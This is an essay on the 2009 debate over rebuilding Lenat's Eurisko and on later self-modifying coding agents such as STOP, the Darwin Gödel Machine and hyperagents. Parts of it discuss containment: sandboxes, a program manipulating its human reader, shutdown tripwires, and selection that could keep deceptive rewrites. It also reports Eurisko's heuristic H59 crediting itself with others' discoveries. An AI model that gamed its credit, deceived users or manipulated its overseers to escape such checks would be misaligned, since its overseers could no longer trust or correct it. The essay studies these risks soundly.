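In Hanson's view, a self-improving program would be one more loop of this kind, and its gains would spread as other people copied them. If the danger is that one project pulls far ahead of everyone else, releasing the program openly makes that less likely, because others can copy it more easily.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what Eurisko had lacked. Yudkowsky thought it lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people move quickly through a space of possibilities. Hanson found it quite plausible that Eurisko lacked everyday knowledge, as Lenat himself had concluded. If Lenat was right, no clever rewriting would have taken Eurisko far without a huge store of facts, and people would have had years of warning while someone assembled one. Language models now have such a store, so the need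 to assemble one no longer delays such programs.

Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI himself, discussed this risk in a 2010 essay on what he called the "scary idea" of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation. He thought a sudden takeoff was possible but very unlikely until some system had clearly shown the general intelligence of a clever human, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. If he was right, a rebuilt Eurisko would be far below the dangerous level, and people would have warning before any system reached it. Developers would still have to stop at that point, and competition gives each of them a reason to continue.

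### Secrecy, and learning from working systems

One member dismissed Yudkowsky's preference for unpublished code as "Security By Obscurity", the computer-security term for hoping that attackers won't find out how a system works. When someone asked what a real solution would look like, the eventual answer was that obscurity makes a rogue more likely to outsmart mainstream researchers, so it is better to keep "the good guys" as well informed as the bad. The good guys can then deploy their own AGI as a countermeasure. The commenter admitted that this dismissal might be too quick.

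Publishing the design was probably dangerous. When someone publishes a flaw in ordinary software, defenders can usually repair it within days. Here the repair would be a Friendly AI, which nobody knew how to build, while a reckless group would only need to copy the design. However, secrecy works only if the reckless group can't get the design elsewhere, and Lenat's articles were in university libraries.

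Yudkowsky had already met a related objection, that developers who delay for safety will lose to developers who don't care about it. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a 2008 essay about his own past errors, he wrote that he suspected AGI researchers could vividly imagine a rival beating them to the result, but not their own mistake killing six billion people. He conceded that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking. Even if he was right about their thinking, the researchers could still have been right about their rivals, so his suspicion doesn't refute the objection.

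Others in the thread doubted that anyone could study safety without a working system. The commenter asciilifeform compared doing so to inventing the ground fault interrupter, a switch that cuts the power when current leaks, before discovering electricity. Another knew of no major program that had been written in full before it was first compiled. A third thought that even a weak, messy program like Eurisko would be worth having as a second example of how intelligence works, since the only example available was the vertebrate brain.

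A commenter who had once agreed with this had come to think that ad hoc programs taught very little, and that careful models, even of toy problems, gave deeper insight than "a dozen 'real projects'". The commenter first called such programs very likely a dead end, "even for destroying the world", but then gave them a small but decent chance of producing strong AI in the near future. Together, these views count strongly against publishing, because they imply some risk and very little gain in knowledge. Someone else mocked ad hoc AI as building aircraft by adding wings and feathers until something flew. The reply was that aeroplanes did come before the theory of how to design them.

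Eurisko's history supports the people who wanted a working system. Lenat could run and monitor the program, which is how he caught the heuristic H59 getting itself credited with other heuristics' discoveries. Haase remarked in 1987 that AI researchers usually set a project aside after a few showpiece examples, and that Lenat's effort to explain AM's problems was somewhat novel. Outsiders can investigate such problems only if they can run the program.

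Yudkowsky kept to theory. MIRI (2014), formerly the Singularity Institute, published a conversation from October 2013 in which he explained his strategy to sceptics, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. He said that civilisation did not seem to be handling friendliness on its own, so he wanted to gather people who could map out the theoretical obstacles. The theory still does not exist, and the institute has since moved its main effort to policy and public communication.

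Someone suggested building a secure sandbox and running a rebuilt Eurisko inside it. Others replied that a person would still have to read the program's output, and a sufficiently intelligent program might manipulate that person. One commenter argued that anyone unwilling to trust the program with their life should not rely on the sandbox either, though he gave no significant probability to a hobbyist's rebuild improving itself any time soon.

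Another proposal was to confine the program to mathematics. It would receive a theorem, return a proof or a refutation, and restart each time so that it could not accumulate information. A critic answered that if knowledge of how it worked got out, people would adapt it to less restricted uses. The proposer replied that this is an argument against working on any kind of AI, or even talking about it. That is a good reply, and it is also an objection to Yudkowsky's sixth step. People could build on almost any result in computer science, so that possibility alone is not enough to determine which results should be withheld.

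### The estimate of 1 in 50,000

The most persistent opponent was rwallace, who thought the warning itself was the danger. He argued that civilisations don't last forever, and that humanity was stuck on one planet with dwindling resources and everyone within range of everyone else's weapons. Escaping would require more advanced technology, and managing its complexity would require smarter software. If the best minds came to fear unfriendly AI and built social networking sites instead, humanity might permanently lose its chance to escape. He imagined a young researcher who would have gained a crucial insight from reimplementing Eurisko, but who instead reconsidered a job offer from a video game company.

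A member, rhollerith, replied that these dangers were slow, some of them on geological timescales, whereas careless AGI research might wipe out civilisation within 30 to 100 years. It seemed unwise to him to increase a fast danger to reduce a slow one. He also asked why more advanced technology would reduce the risk from weapons more than it increased it. rwallace agreed that humanity would probably still exist in a century, but thought it might have lost its chance to get off the planet by then.

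Another commenter complained that too many things had to be true at once for this to work, and put a number on each:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Progress depends crucially on breakthroughs in managing complexity | 0.5 |
| Strong recursive self-improvement is impossible | 0.9 |
| Human-level AGI in the near future is neither dangerous nor possible | 0.9 |
| Someone working on AGI is nonetheless crucial to those breakthroughs | 0.1 |
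| Worries about friendliness put that person off | 0.01 |
| The window for scientific progress is short | 0.05 |

The product is 0.00002025, or about 1 in 50,000. An earlier comment in the exchange had suggested that a possible catastrophe deserves at least some attention once its probability reaches 1 in 10,000, so on these figures the objection does not meet that threshold.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one assumes that all the earlier conditions hold. The commenter seems to have estimated them separately, though some are clearly correlated. If the crucial person likes to tinker with programs such as Eurisko, they are much more likely than the average scientist to read LessWrong and heed its warnings. Raising that probability from 0.01 to 0.1, and the chance of a short window from 0.05 to 0.2, gives a result of about 1 in 1,200, well above the threshold for attention.

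Two of the conditions don't belong in the product, because a warning that drives away a crucial researcher does its damage whether or not recursive self-improvement is possible. The impossibility of self-improvement affects only whether the warning also does some good. Removing the two conditions makes little difference to the total, which becomes 1 in 40,000. More importantly, the list covers only harm that comes through one indispensable person. It omits the harm that a general fear of AI could do by slowing research a little in many places.

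The same method makes the warning about Eurisko look just as improbable. Suppose that someone finishes the rebuild (0.2), that it teaches the field something new (0.1), that the lesson matters for AGI (0.05), that it causes AGI to come before Friendly AI (0.05), and that catastrophe follows (0.5). The product is again 1 in 40,000. These numbers are invented, but so were the commenter's. Any story about the distant effects of one hobby project will have a tiny probability once it is split into enough steps, so the small product is not much of a reason to dismiss rwallace in particular. A better test, from the earlier comment, is whether the danger from suppressing technology exceeds the danger from AI. On that question, rhollerith's point about speed seems stronger than any of the arithmetic if AI is a fast danger, which rwallace did not grant.

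### How people in the thread handled information

Nobody set rules about what members could post, but some of them were careful. Richard Kennaway put three of Lenat's papers online and gave the address in pieces so that Google would not find them. This probably wasn't a safety measure, since the journal was charging for the articles, and Kennaway considered Friendly AI a "real but remote problem" and told those who wanted to build something to go for it. The member who asked whether it would be irresponsible to link to Haase's thesis does seem to have been concerned about safety, since the same comment also asked how worried people should be about the American military's funding of strong AI.

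After a reader responded to his warning with "You just made me want to participate even more!", Yudkowsky said that he avoided naming dangerous approaches in advance. He plainly knew that a warning shows people where to look. He warned about such an approach only after someone had advocated it, when the idea was already public.

Other members showed no hesitation. One linked to a working version of AM that one of his professors had written. When Eurisko's code turned up in 2023, people posted in the same thread to say where to find it, and no one there objected.

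### Whether the argument fits trained systems

In 2009 Yudkowsky was comparing hand-written heuristics with a theory that did not yet exist. Programmers don't write the rules of today's base models, and the models are trained by a mathematically well-defined procedure in which an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. But nobody has a theory that explains in any detail what the finished weights compute or what goals the model has ended up with. By Yudkowsky's criterion this approach is still ad hoc, because training keeps whatever reduces the error.

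Yudkowsky had already argued with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard about training AIs. Hibbard wanted them to learn good values through reinforcement, or learning from rewards. In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that his objection applied to supervised learning and reinforcement in general, and that a defender could always appeal to some unspecified algorithm without the problem. Hibbard (2006) replied under the same heading that Yudkowsky had not shown a general problem and was relying on specific, primitive examples.

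Hibbard was more right than he seemed about what training can teach. When asked how to end poverty, a present-day chat model does not suggest killing the poor, and no one had to write a formal definition of "poverty" to prevent it. But a model can identify what people want without being reliably motivated to do it. Friendly AI requires motivations that survive repeated self-modification, and good answers from a model that isn't modifying itself are weak evidence of that.

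So the argument covers trained systems, but it covers so many of them that it is less useful for deciding what to publish. In 2009 one commenter guessed that the next real step toward AGI might be a rebuilt Eurisko or someone "running a neural net on a supercomputer", and the second guess was right. The largest advances toward AGI by ad hoc methods are now new base models, which companies train at enormous expense, and a published scaffold adds comparatively little to them.

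Yudkowsky's distinction still matters when a trained agent starts rewriting itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents for their scores on coding tasks, so it would keep a rewrite that raised the score even if it also made the agent more likely to deceive its users.

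## Whether the caution looks excessive in hindsight

In April 2024, five months after Eurisko's code turned up, wodow posted the revived program to Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. One commenter quoted Yudkowsky's 2009 warning against rebuilding Eurisko and called it "way too overcautious", but admitted that this might be "just the benefit of hindsight". Another compared such fears to the panic over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people thought would make black holes and destroy the Earth.

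Hindsight can't fully explain the complaint that the caution was excessive, because people on the same site were already making it in June 2009, when the thread *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* was new. Nobody in that discussion could run Eurisko either. One participant objected that Yudkowsky had exaggerated a speculative and very unlikely risk to justify holding back progress that would almost certainly do good.

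Whether the caution looks excessive also depends on the claim being judged. Yudkowsky's 2009 warning was about what a rebuild might lead to, not about Eurisko itself, so he would have predicted that Eurisko would run harmlessly on somebody's laptop in 2024. That outcome is a better test of his 2001 claim that Lenat took a risk by starting the program at all. People often attach a figure of 5 percent to that claim.

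### Where the 5 percent comes from

The figure comes from *Making HAL Your Pal*, a *Wired* profile (McCullagh, 2001). McCullagh reported that when "one researcher booted up a program he hoped would be AI-like", Yudkowsky believed there was a 5 percent chance that the Singularity was about to happen. (The Singularity is a point at which progress becomes too fast for anyone to predict what comes next.) McCullagh was paraphrasing Yudkowsky and named neither the researcher nor the program.

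Taken literally, the sentence can't be about Eurisko. Yudkowsky was 21 in April 2001, so he was one or two years old when Lenat won his first tournament in July 1981. Either McCullagh meant another program, or Yudkowsky was saying what chance a sensible person should have given Eurisko at the time.

LessWrong members discussed the article in 2014 and took the second view. One called Eurisko "the 5% risk program". Another complained that McCullagh had left out the important context that nobody had ever turned on a program like it and that people knew much less about AI then. This member thought the omission made the sentence untruthful, though not literally false. The same member linked to Yudkowsky's April 2001 message to SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity, but didn't quote a number from it.

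Yudkowsky's own published words are milder. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length plan for building Friendly AI, he wrote that Lenat took "a real (albeit tiny) risk" when he first switched Eurisko on. He admitted that this now sounded absurd, but argued that a hard takeoff was at least a theoretical possibility, because nobody knew at the time that this style of AI was a dead end or that the computers of the day were too weak for human-level intelligence. He gave no percentage, and the risk he compared it with in the same passage was three in a million. Few people would call a 5 percent chance of upending human existence tiny. A commenter in wodow's thread who remembered the old mailing lists recalled only the claim that Lenat should have seen "a non-zero chance".

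Yudkowsky emailed McCullagh on the day the profile appeared. *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* (McCullagh and Yudkowsky, 2001) prints extracts from that email. In them Yudkowsky makes several complaints, mostly that the profile was too much about him and too little about his ideas, and he even rewords one of his own quotations. He doesn't object to the 5 percent figure, which is evidence that he had said it, but weak evidence because he may have objected in a part of the email that McCullagh didn't publish.

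Yudkowsky certainly thought in 2001 that starting Eurisko had been a real risk. The number comes from one reporter's paraphrase and fits badly with what he wrote himself. The 2014 argument is still worth following because it is about how to judge a fear that didn't come true, which doesn't depend on who held the fear.

### Two lumps of uranium

The sceptic in the 2014 exchange, while conceding the benefit of hindsight, argued that anyone who had given Eurisko a 5 percent chance of a takeoff was "substantially too paranoid". The sceptic's reason was that Eurisko had fallen far short of one, and so had Lenat's next project, Cyc, despite vastly more computing power and decades of further work.

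Someone replied that "it didn't even come close" was not enough to show that the caution was excessive, and compared the case to an atomic bomb. The replier knew how a bomb works in principle but not how much uranium-238 it takes to reach critical mass, the amount at which a chain reaction sustains itself. If somebody proposed smashing two fist-sized lumps together, the replier would give about a 50 percent chance of a massive explosion, and perhaps a 10 percent chance that it takes ten times as much uranium. Even if it did take ten times as much, 50 percent would have been a reasonable estimate for someone who didn't know. Someone who had done the mathematics would have given a probability close to 0 or 1, but nobody had done the mathematics for Eurisko.

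Yudkowsky had also compared the critical mass of a bomb to a threshold of intelligence for self-improvement. His *making microsingularities* (2001) describes a view in which an AI that reaches a certain level "flashes off to superintelligence" soon afterwards.

A third person then pointed out that uranium-238 can't explode, because no amount of it will sustain a chain reaction. Bombs use a different isotope, uranium-235. Even banging two lumps of uranium-235 together by hand would cause only a fairly large explosion and a lethal dose of radiation, because the reaction would blow the pieces apart too early.

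The correction was meant as a tangent, but it reveals a real gap in the analogy. The replier had allowed for having too little uranium but not for having the wrong kind. By 2001 Yudkowsky thought that programs like Eurisko were the wrong kind. A careful person in 1980 should have allowed for that too and lowered the estimate. If there was an even chance that no amount of this sort of program would ever take off, an estimate of 5 percent should have been 2.5 percent. That modest change doesn't make the original figure paranoid.

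### What could people have known in 1980?

The sceptic thought AI researchers of that period were too optimistic even given the evidence they had, because they had no good reason to believe that recognising objects or understanding language would be easy. The sceptic also thought an estimate for Eurisko should have accounted for how weak the computers were and how little the program's heuristics could change. The other side asked how anyone at the time could have known how much computing power mattered, and insisted that the first self-modifying program was a qualitative leap.

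Hans Moravec, who worked in the same Stanford laboratory as Lenat, recognized the limits of the hardware and argued in the 1970s that computers were far too weak for human-level intelligence. But his was one opinion among many, and a very efficient program might have needed less computing power than he supposed. Yudkowsky wrote that the threshold for takeoff depends on both computing power and how good the AI is at rewriting its own code, so Eurisko would have had to be extraordinarily good at rewriting its code to take off on such slow machines.

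Lenat had direct evidence that Eurisko was not close to runaway self-improvement, because AM had stalled and his first years of work on Eurisko had gone badly. He went through many versions of Eurisko, each slightly better than the last, and looked at the results of each, so it is misleading to talk about the moment when he switched it on. Physicists approach a critical mass in much the same way, adding a little material at a time and checking how fast the neutron count climbs. An outsider in 1980 might reasonably have been as ignorant as someone putting lumps of uranium together without knowing the critical mass, but Lenat had seen years of results, and for him a 5 percent estimate of the risk would have been much too high.

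It is easier to call the caution excessive now that the outcome is known. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some people read no ending, and others read that a particular one of the four had happened. People gave a higher probability to whichever ending they had read. For example, those who read no ending gave a British victory a probability of about a third, while those who read that the British had won gave it well over half. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as though they didn't know the ending, but it still influenced their answers.

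The sceptic of 2014 claimed to have kept hindsight bias in mind, and someone replied that this does very little. Fischhoff's second experiment supports the reply. Everyone now knows that Eurisko did nothing dramatic, so a 5 percent risk would sound silly today even if it had been a fair estimate. That removes one reason to think the estimate was too high, but gives no reason to think it was right. Yudkowsky also made his judgement in retrospect. He was trying to correct for hindsight, and it is hard to know how large a correction to make.

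One way around the problem is to look at what people thought beforehand. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had regarded Eurisko as a risk. He found this disturbing because the Manhattan Project scientists had taken a far smaller probability seriously. People were right not to see Eurisko as a danger, but apparently not because anyone had worked it out.

The sceptic also put the chance of human-level or runaway AI within the next two years at no more than 0.2 percent. Two years later, neither had arrived. But someone who had said 5 percent would also have expected nothing to happen, so the result is little evidence for one estimate over the other.

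### How much a harmless run proves

The same problem affects Eurisko, and it is easier to see with numbers. Take two views of the program and give them equal odds before the first run. On one view, every run has a 5 percent chance of a takeoff. On the other, no run has any chance. After $n$ independent runs without a takeoff, the probability that the first view is correct is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95^n}{0.5 \times 0.95^n + 0.5} = \frac{0.95^n}{0.95^n + 1}.$$

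Suppose that on one view, each run of a system like Eurisko has a 5 percent chance of taking off, that on another it has no chance, and that the two views start out equally likely. One harmless run lowers the probability of the first view from 50 percent to 48.7 percent. Twenty harmless runs lower it to 26.4 percent, and 58 are needed to bring it below 5 percent. If the risk on the first view is instead 1 in 1,000, twenty harmless runs lower its probability only to 49.5 percent. The fact that Eurisko didn't take off is therefore very little evidence against the view that there was a small chance it would.

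Even the figure for twenty runs overstates the evidence from them, because runs of Eurisko aren't independent. The 5 percent reflected uncertainty about whether a program of that kind, on machines of that kind, could take off at all, and the answer was presumably the same for every run. In the extreme case, there is a 5 percent chance that such a program takes off whenever someone runs it, and otherwise it never does. The first harmless run then settles the matter and the next nineteen add nothing, so the figure for the person who said 5 percent stays at 48.7.

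Close relatives such as Haase's Cyrano add little for the same reason. Cyc also adds little, because it was never a program for rewriting its own heuristics. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth for billions of years at higher energies than the collider can reach, which amounts to an enormous number of trials. Programs that rewrite themselves had no comparable record.

However, "it didn't even come close" contains more information than "nothing happened". A program of the dangerous kind would probably have shown some sign of it before stopping, such as improvements that came faster and faster or a successful rewrite of its own control loop. Suppose that the worried view expects a sign like this in 60 percent of harmless runs, and the other view expects one in only 10 percent. A single harmless run without any such sign then moves the worried view from 50 percent to

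$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.4}{0.95 \times 0.4 + 0.9} \approx 30\%.$$

We learn about as much from that as from seventeen independent runs where we know only that nothing happened. Knowing why a program stalled is far more informative than knowing only that it stalled. This general point doesn't depend on the 60 and the 10, which are invented.

The Manhattan Project's fear of igniting the atmosphere ended similarly. According to Yudkowsky, people allegedly put the probability at three in a million before the first bomb test in 1945. A single test without ignition could hardly have changed anyone's mind about a risk that small. A calculation that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote up in 1946 ruled it out. There is no such calculation for Eurisko, but Lenat's account of its failures is a partial substitute, and the sceptic of 2014 had a better case than the uranium analogy suggested.

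### Whether it was a bad decision

A decision can be right even if the forecast behind it turns out to be wrong, as when someone buys fire insurance and never has a fire. Yudkowsky (2001) drew a similar distinction in *Keeping AI at bay*, objecting to treating a 60 percent existential risk (a risk to humanity as a whole) and a 20 percent one as "identical total disasters". He attributed this attitude to Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted people to give up research on certain technologies. Yudkowsky believed at the time that slowing AI research would increase the risk, so he opposed it even though he thought that starting Eurisko had been dangerous. He became glad that Eurisko's code was secret only after he came to hold other beliefs.

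In 2001, Yudkowsky recommended an "improvements counter" for a program like Eurisko. The program would count every new heuristic, successful adjustment or discovery. If it normally made 1,000 of these a day, then 50,000 within 24 hours would make it save its state, shut down and page the programmers. It would check the count after each improvement, because "a lot can happen in an hour". Another version would count from the last time a person approved the changes, so the programmers could go on holiday for two weeks without worrying much. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the counter would miss a takeoff that consisted of a few very good improvements, or one that finished within the first 50,000.

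A counter would have been a sensible precaution even if the risk was tiny. About 4.5 billion people were alive in 1981, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to 13,500 expected deaths. Preventing 1% of those would be well worth an afternoon's programming. On these figures, Lenat made a mistake by not installing a counter, although nothing went wrong.

Withholding the code is harder to evaluate. The relevant probability is the additional chance of catastrophe that publication would have caused. It excludes the risk Lenat had already taken when he first ran the program, whether that was 5 percent or some other figure. In the 2009 Hacker News discussion, someone joked that believers in Friendly AI wouldn't be satisfied with a 99.999 percent chance of avoiding disaster. Another commenter would happily have accepted those odds if they were "a real number, calculated by some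 trustworthy method".

The remaining 0.001 percent would be 68,000 expected deaths in a world of 6.8 billion people. If publishing Eurisko would have added that much risk, Lenat was right to keep it to himself, even if historians of AI lost something as a result. But nobody can reliably calculate the added risk. It could be a million times smaller, or less than a tenth of one expected death. It could even be negative, if the code would have taught people enough about safety.

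The harm from secrecy is smaller but much more certain. Lenat published his main article in 1983 and the code became public in 2023, so for forty years nobody else could check his results. A commenter in wodow's thread called Eurisko arguably the most interesting achievement in AI until about 2019, when GPT-2, an early language model, came out, but suspected that its successes were "slightly overblown and heavily guided by a human hand". Anyone with the code could have tested that suspicion in the 1980s. Another commenter had studied symbolic AI at European universities, earned a doctorate and worked in the field for years without hearing of Eurisko until that week.

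Secrecy also kept outsiders from seeing the evidence that would have done most to calm their fears. They had to take Lenat's word for how and why Eurisko stalled. A commenter who remembered the early mailing lists said people there spoke of the program in "reverent tones". They would have been less likely to revere or fear it if they had been able to watch it crash while editing its own control loops.

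Withholding details may also hinder the builder. *Making HAL Your Pal* (Arctic Fox, 2001) quotes Adrian Tymes, who told Yudkowsky that, in his experience with complex systems, publishing notes detailed enough for someone else to build the thing is "a practical prerequisite" to building it. Lenat built Eurisko without releasing the code, so this can't be true in every case. But others with access to the code might have found the faults in its heuristics sooner than he did.

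Yudkowsky's warning did not cause most of these losses, because Lenat had already kept the code private for more than twenty years by then. The warning could only have discouraged people from rebuilding the program, and it may not have stopped anyone.

Yudkowsky lost some credibility because of his caution. He told McCullagh in 2001 that he wouldn't be surprised if "the Final Dawn" came the next day, and more than 24 years later it hasn't come. One Hacker News commenter in 2024 asked why anyone takes him seriously, and complained that talk of a hard takeoff distracts from mass unemployment, propaganda and the concentration of power in large AI companies. If a later self-improving program is dangerous, people who remember the fuss about Eurisko may be slower to believe it.

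## Experiments with published systems that rewrite their own code

People who argued about Eurisko had to rely mostly on Lenat's account of it. Since 2023, several teams have built self-modifying agents on top of language models and published their methods, usually with the code. The more careful teams also ran a version in which the part that makes the changes stays fixed, which gives some idea of how much self-modification adds. A few tried the same code with different base models, and those results are the most useful for judging whether code that is harmless today will stay harmless.

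### The Self-Taught Optimizer

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch et al., 2023) starts with a short program called an improver. The improver takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Because the improver is also code, it can work on itself.

Let $L$ be the language model, $u$ the score for some task and $s$ a first attempt at that task. The quality of an improver $I$ is the average score of the solutions it produces over a set $D$ of tasks:

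$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(u,s) \in D} u\big(I(u, s, L)\big).$$

In each round, the current improver rewrites its own code, using $\hat{u}$ as the score:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L).$$

Only the scaffold changes. The model's weights stay as they were.

The main test was a puzzle about strings of ten zeros and ones. Each string has a label showing whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd or even, but some labels are wrong. The program has to predict the labels of new strings, and guessing gets half of them right. With GPT-4 as the model, the first improver averaged about 61%, and the average rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. In some rewrites, GPT-4 made the improver keep a list of its best attempts or work on one function at a time. Some of GPT-4's ideas resembled methods that researchers published only after its training data ended.

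Zelikman and colleagues then tried one of the better improvers on five other tasks without changing it further. It beat the original improver on all of them, but the gains varied widely. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on a standard logic puzzle, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

The same code lowered the average score when GPT-3.5, a weaker model, did the rewriting, and only 3 of 25 runs improved by at least 3%. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed edits that did little damage to a short solution but broke the longer improver, much as blind edits had broken AM's longer definitions. Scores also fell with Mixtral, another weaker model, whose weights are public, but more slowly, because most of its changes were trivial, such as better documentation. Zelikman and colleagues thought their method was unlikely to work consistently with any open model of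 the time.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Self-Taught Optimizer rewrote a program of a few dozen lines. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to a complete coding agent. Their Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. SWE-bench has real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot has smaller exercises in several programming languages.

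A round starts with the choice of a parent from the archive, which at first contains a single agent. The system gives each archived agent $i$ a weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solved and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. It then draws a parent at random in proportion to these weights. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. After nine working children its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only a fifth of the tasks. So the search favours good agents but keeps returning to neglected ones.

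A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed, and writes a proposal for one general improvement. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, implements the proposal in its own code, and the result is the child.

The system then tests the child on ten benchmark tasks, mainly to check that the child can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best so far attempts another 140. Testing in stages saves money, since 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

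A child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive even if it scored worse than its parent. The system discards the others, which on SWE-bench were nearly half of all children. Keeping lower-scoring agents turned out to be useful, since two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents.

Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full benchmark is the fairer measure, because picking the best of many agents by their scores on 50 tasks partly selects for luck on those tasks.

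The changes behind these gains were sensible but ordinary. The first agent could edit a file only by overwriting the whole file, and a descendant gained a command to replace one passage. Later agents made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. Zhang and colleagues had deliberately made the first agent simple to leave room for improvement, so part of the 30-point gain on SWE-bench came from fixing its initial limitations. The final agent was about as good as the best open-source agent that people had designed for SWE-bench, and worse than the best closed ones.

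### How much self-modification added

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

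The version in which the first agent makes every change still searches for better agents, but doesn't use them to make further changes. It achieved 19 of the 30 points that the full system gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so most of the improvement came from ordinary search with a language model. The remaining 11 and 10 points came from recursion, in which better agents make better changes.

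The full system gained those last points at more than twice the cost, about $22,000 on SWE-bench compared with about $10,000 for the version with a fixed modifier. Spending the extra money on the fixed version might not have helped, because its gains levelled off early. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the full system would also level off in a longer run.

It is also unclear how much of the difference is due to chance. On Polyglot, the scores of 38.0% and 28.0% correspond to 19 and 14 tasks solved. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so it seems to beat the fixed version fairly reliably. The SWE-bench comparison appears to rest on a single run of each version, which is understandable given the cost, but the 11-point difference is much less certain as a result.

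Another worry is that an agent could have acquired built-in solutions, because the model that proposed changes could read the private tests used to mark the answers. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this. Better evidence comes from testing an agent on a benchmark that played no part in its development. The best agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent developed on Polyglot. The best Polyglot agent showed only a small benefit on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against 20.0% for the initial agent.

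*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) reported similar scores at about the same time with a simpler method. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the best agent so far directs the next change. One of its sub-agents studies the archive and proposes an improvement, and another writes it. The score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened version of the benchmark, again without training any weights. In the table, the variant that always uses the best agent as the parent imitates this method and ends about ten points below the full Darwin Gödel Machine. The two teams used different tasks, so the 53% doesn't contradict that result.

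### Choosing parents by their descendants

An agent that scores well doesn't necessarily produce good descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) therefore estimates an agent's promise from the results of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants, and uses the estimate to decide which branch to extend. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine instead requires proof that a change is useful before making it. Under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of every clade could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's machine, but real systems can only estimate that value.

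*Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that this search beat earlier self-improving coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot while using fewer hours of processor time. The team ran the search with GPT-5 mini, a small model, then switched the finished agent to the larger GPT-5 and tested it on SWE-bench Lite, another version of the benchmark. The agent matched the best officially checked results of human-designed agents. The paper calls this "human-level", meaning comparable to those agents, not to human programmers.

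Other successors do not use a long search. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, the subject of *Live-SWE-agent* (2025), as an agent that changes its own scaffold while working on a problem, mostly by making new tools. The agent may therefore finish a job with tools that nobody has tested.

### Letting the improver improve itself

In all of the Darwin Gödel Machine's runs, no agent could change one important part of the system, the human-written instructions for turning a failed task into a request for an improvement. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argued in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* that existing agents in general mostly improve through fixed loops designed by people. They argued that such loops carry over poorly to new kinds of task and don't keep up as agents become more capable.

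The Darwin Gödel Machine evaluates its agents on coding benchmarks. Changing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at the benchmark should also get better at modifying itself. This wouldn't be true of a task like poetry, because writing better poems wouldn't make an agent better at editing its own code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the part that makes improvements inside the code that the system can change. A hyperagent is a single program with a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The first meta agent's only instruction is to modify any part of the codebase. In the main experiments, the base model, the tests and the rule for choosing which earlier version to modify stay fixed.

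On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the older system when both used the same model settings and ran for 80 rounds. Their median score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7% over five runs. The more interesting results come from tasks outside coding, such as predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The reward function is the rule that scores the robot's performance during training.

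After 100 rounds, the median hyperagent predicted 71.0% of acceptance decisions correctly, up from zero. With a fixed meta agent, the median stayed at zero. The robot score rose from 0.060 to 0.372 with hyperagents, but only to 0.213 with a fixed meta agent.

These comparisons probably make self-modification look better than it is. The first agent scored zero on paper review because it didn't put its answers in the required format, so its score doesn't show how well the model could predict which papers would be accepted. Learning the format accounts for some of the gain, as the paper acknowledges. A fixed meta agent with such a bare instruction is also a weak baseline. When people adapted the older Darwin Gödel Machine to these tasks by hand, it reached 59.0% and 0.348, and the differences from the hyperagents were not statistically significant. The hyperagents seem to have adapted themselves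 to the tasks about as well as a competent researcher would have adapted them, which is still impressive.

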